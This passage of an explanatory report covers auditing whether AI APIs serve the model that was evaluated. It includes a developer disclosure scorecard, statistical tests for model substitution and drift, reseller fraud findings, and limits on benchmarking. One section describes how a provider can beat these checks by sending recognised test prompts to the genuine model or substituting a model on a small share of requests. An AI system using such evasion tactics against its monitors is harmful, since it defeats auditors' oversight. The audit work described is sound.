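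The scorecard has 29 questions for developers, worth up to 37 points in total, on version names, change logs, the retirement of old models, safety reports, repeatability and outside monitoring. It has another four questions for hosts. Abraham and Bucknall fixed the scoring rules in advance, and one person gave all the scores using public documents and ordinary API access. The rater recorded a source, a date and a passage for each score, making more than 270 records. If every developer scored zero on a question, that prompted a search for counterexamples.

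Relying on one rater is a weakness, because some questions call for judgement. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score and whether the rater had treated similar cases alike. This audit could catch careless scoring, but the co-author didn't rescore the companies, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree.

The developers averaged 16.4 points, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Meta's hosted API was open only to some users for part of the study, which limited what the rater could check. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals:

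| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated identifiers in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of identifiers fixed to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names a fixed snapshot available in the API | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way for outsiders to link an API response to the evaluation of that model | 0 of 9 |
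| The identity of the snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |

(Two of the nine have no comparable chatbot.)

Anthropic is the developer that names a fixed snapshot. Since the Claude 4.6 models, its identifiers have not included a date, but each refers to one snapshot. Anthropic states that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. Abraham and Bucknall consider the criterion only partly met, because some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest obtained across several snapshots.

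To link a response to an evaluation, the customer would have to confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers used for the response were the ones evaluated. No developer offers a public way to do that. A matching model name, even one with a date, is only the provider's claim, because the software could keep returning the same identifier after an engineer loaded different weights on the server.

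These scores measure disclosure. A zero doesn't mean that a company switched models secretly.

### From a name to a tested model

GPT-5 is one of the better-documented models, but an auditor still has to guess which API snapshot produced the results in its system card. The card reports results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main without matching them to the dated snapshots in the API. OpenAI published the card on 7 August 2025 and explains in it that the API gives direct access to the thinking model, so the obvious guess is that gpt-5-2025-08-07 produced the gpt-5-thinking results.

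The guess may well be right, but it rests on a matching date. OpenAI could have run some tests on a slightly earlier checkpoint, as it did with o1. For gpt-5-main the auditor doesn't have a good guess, because OpenAI's list of models in the API includes only the thinking model and its smaller versions. She also can't tell which revision of OpenAI's usage policies applied to the tested system, because the policies cover the whole service rather than particular snapshots. OpenAI could settle the main question with one sentence stating which snapshot each label refers to. That would give the auditor a clear claim, but not proof of what the API serves.

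DeepSeek's customers have a different problem, because the name deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. A test result for "deepseek-chat" therefore described a superseded model after about two months on average. DeepSeek kept the name so that existing software would continue to work. When it released V2.5, it upgraded both deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder to that model. DeepSeek recorded these changes in its release notes, so customers who read them could work out which model they had used on a given day.

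Other companies also change which model a name refers to. Anthropic warns in its documentation that aliases "update over time", Google Vertex AI points its automatic alias at the latest stable Gemini model, and Groq redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer variants. A customer who relies on an attestation should therefore request a fixed identifier wherever one exists and save the identifier returned with each answer.

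### The same weights on different hosts

A customer may also reach the attested model through another company, whose numerical precision and content filters may differ from the developer's.

At 4 bits per weight, each weight is stored as one of only 16 codes, so weights that differed slightly in the original may become equal. Each rounding error is small, but together they change the probabilities from which the model picks its next token. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to publish the precision of each model it serves, so customers of the other six have to ask for it.

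A content filter matters most in a test of dangerous knowledge. If an evaluator tested GPT-5 on Azure OpenAI, the default filter there could hide correct answers and make the model look safer than it is on OpenAI's own API, which doesn't have that filter.

Hosts also retire models on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September. Bedrock kept serving Cohere's command-r-03-2024 for about eleven months after Cohere retired it. An attestation can therefore still matter to customers after the developer stops offering the model.

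Replicate makes checking easier because, according to Abraham and Bucknall, it identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash on the day of the test, and a customer can later request the version with that hash. Abraham and Bucknall treat this as proof that the served files are identical to the evaluated ones. That seems slightly too strong, because the customer still has to trust Replicate, which runs the servers, to load the version she requested. The evaluator should also record the developer's weight hash, because the two hashes may differ even for the same weights.

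### Comparing answers statistically

Without a usable hash, the customer can still compare behaviour. Since even an unchanged model gives varying answers, she has to compare many of them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted reference copy of the model, and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

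MMD = S(R, R) + S(A, A) − 2 × S(R, A)

S is the average similarity of two separate answers to the same prompt. Both answers come from the reference in S(R, R), both come from the API in S(A, A), and one comes from each in S(R, A). In the version that worked best, similarity is the number of positions at which both answers have the same token.

Suppose the reference gives "the red fox" and "the red dog", and the API gives "a red fox" and "a grey fox". The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two API answers. The four mixed pairs match in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If both sources had the same distribution of answers, its expected value would be zero.

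The tester checks whether a value is too large to be due to chance by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recalculating the value after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the tester reports a difference.

Gao and colleagues' test detected models they had quantized or watermarked at a median rate of 77.4%, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, or 250 requests. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that makes a model's text recognisable.) The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected further training of a small Llama model more than half the time after only 42 training steps. It almost always detected a swap to a different model, but the rate fell to about 75% for some pairs of Llama models.

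In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 Llama services from nine hosts. They used a stricter 1% threshold and flagged a service only if its answers matched neither the full-precision weights nor the 16-bit version. Eleven services failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test, and the answers from its Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo's were. This doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model, because its answers also varied less than the original's, which a different sampling setting could cause. Together AI passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that no tested provider saw the results before publication.

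The Llama audit was possible because anyone can download the reference weights. For a closed model, the reference has to be earlier answers from the same API. K-1's evaluator could collect these in April by sending harmless public prompts alongside the secret test, then publish the answers with the certificate. The customer could send the same prompts in June and compare the answers. Because the developer could learn to recognise public prompts, the evaluator should also keep a private set for its own checks.

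### Substitution by a provider that wants to avoid detection

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that most simple checks fail when a provider tries to hide that it is serving a cheaper model. Classifiers trained to tell the text of quantized models from that of the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its size or precision gave a correct answer less than 5% of the time. Benchmark scores barely differed, with a quantized copy of Llama-3-70B scoring 77.8% on a general knowledge test and the original scoring 78.2%.

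The MMD test also did worse than in the earlier work. It detected 8-bit weights in smaller models less than 20% of the time, although Gao and colleagues had found it strong against every alteration except 16-bit precision. Its power seems to depend heavily on the model and the set-up. With larger models, a provider could defeat the test by sending only 20% of requests to the quantized copy, which made the detection rate no better than chance.

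A provider could also recognise benchmark or test prompts, send them to the genuine model, and answer all other requests with the cheaper one. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method works reliably against a determined provider, and favour hardware attestation.

### Cheaper tests for routine monitoring

Most changes are probably not attempts to deceive auditors, and newer tests for these changes are cheap enough to run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the log probabilities some APIs return, which show how likely the model considered each candidate token. The test repeatedly sends the single letter "x", averages the values for the first token of the reply, and checks whether the averages have shifted. In experiments with open models, it could detect a single step of further training.

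Researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, and none occurred on the 19 services run by OpenAI. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the count remains unconfirmed. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It also needs log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

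*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text a model returns. It searches for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first tokens. At a temperature of zero, even a tiny change in the weights can then make one of those tokens stop appearing. In a 23-day trial, 8 of 53 services showed a lasting change. One of these changes matched an entry in Together AI's change log. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, so customers who kept using the old name got a different model.

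In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, so the frequencies serve as a fingerprint. The test detected substitutions at high rates across 240 combinations of claimed and substituted models.

| Method | What the tester needs | Reported cost |
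|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Longer text answers and a reference | Under $1 per audit |
| Log probabilities | An API that returns them | $0.14 a year |
| Evenly split prompts | A visible first token | $2.20 a year |
| Choices from a list | A trusted source of the claimed model | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |

The yearly figures are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. At similar prices, hourly model equality testing would cost $146 a year.

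These checks matter most for unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model services from three such companies, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. Researchers had used these or similar resellers in 187 papers. An attestation of Gemini is of little use to someone who gets "Gemini" from such a reseller. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint supports a conclusion about the model's identity but does not prove it.

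### What a match leaves open

If K-1's answers in June match those from April, the customer has evidence that its behaviour on those prompts has not changed much, but she has not verified the weights. A test with 250 requests can easily miss a small change, or a substitute model that handles only a few requests.

She can also miss a change to the safeguards. Suppose the developer switches off K-1's biology classifier in May. The model's answers to questions about colours or encyclopedia articles will stay the same, and she could get a match on every test in the table. To check the classifier, she needs trigger prompts like those the evaluator of K-rc2 used.

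A mismatch is ambiguous too. Miao and colleagues found that changed settings alone could make an unchanged model fail, and a hidden system prompt or a search tool could do the same. The size of the difference is a poor guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared services on a coding test, the MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps. If the customer finds a mismatch, she should ask the evaluator to rerun the secret test rather than assume that K-1 has become more dangerous.

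False alarms accumulate as well. If she tests an unchanged K-1 every week at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, she has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. At the 0.1% level the chance falls to about 5%, but she will miss more small changes. A sensible compromise is to run a small test each week and confirm any alarm with a larger test on new answers.

Because outside tests have these gaps, Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to define which changes a provider must report. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a new evaluation, and measurable drift on a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. The provider would also have to log any change to a system prompt, classifier or routing rule within a fixed period. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and they acknowledge that a provider could keep a model's behaviour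 stable on the chosen prompts while it drifted on others. The log of component changes looks most useful for attestations, since it would record changes to the classifier that K-1's customer might otherwise overlook.

### Terms of service that restrict testing

The customer may also need permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere explicitly forbids using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could extend to benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

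The count of six therefore includes one explicit ban and five clauses that might not apply to a hospital or university checking a model it uses. Uncertainty about those clauses can still deter people from checking. In July 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. An independent auditor could reasonably worry about losing access to the model she is trying to check.

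Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for researchers and auditors who test in good faith, publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. The timing of the notice matters, because a provider that knows about a test in advance could send the auditor's requests to the genuine model.

Even without a new law, K-1's evaluator can ask the developer, before signing the certificate, to agree in writing that any customer may run the published reference prompts and publish the results. If the developer refuses, the evaluator can record the refusal in the certificate.
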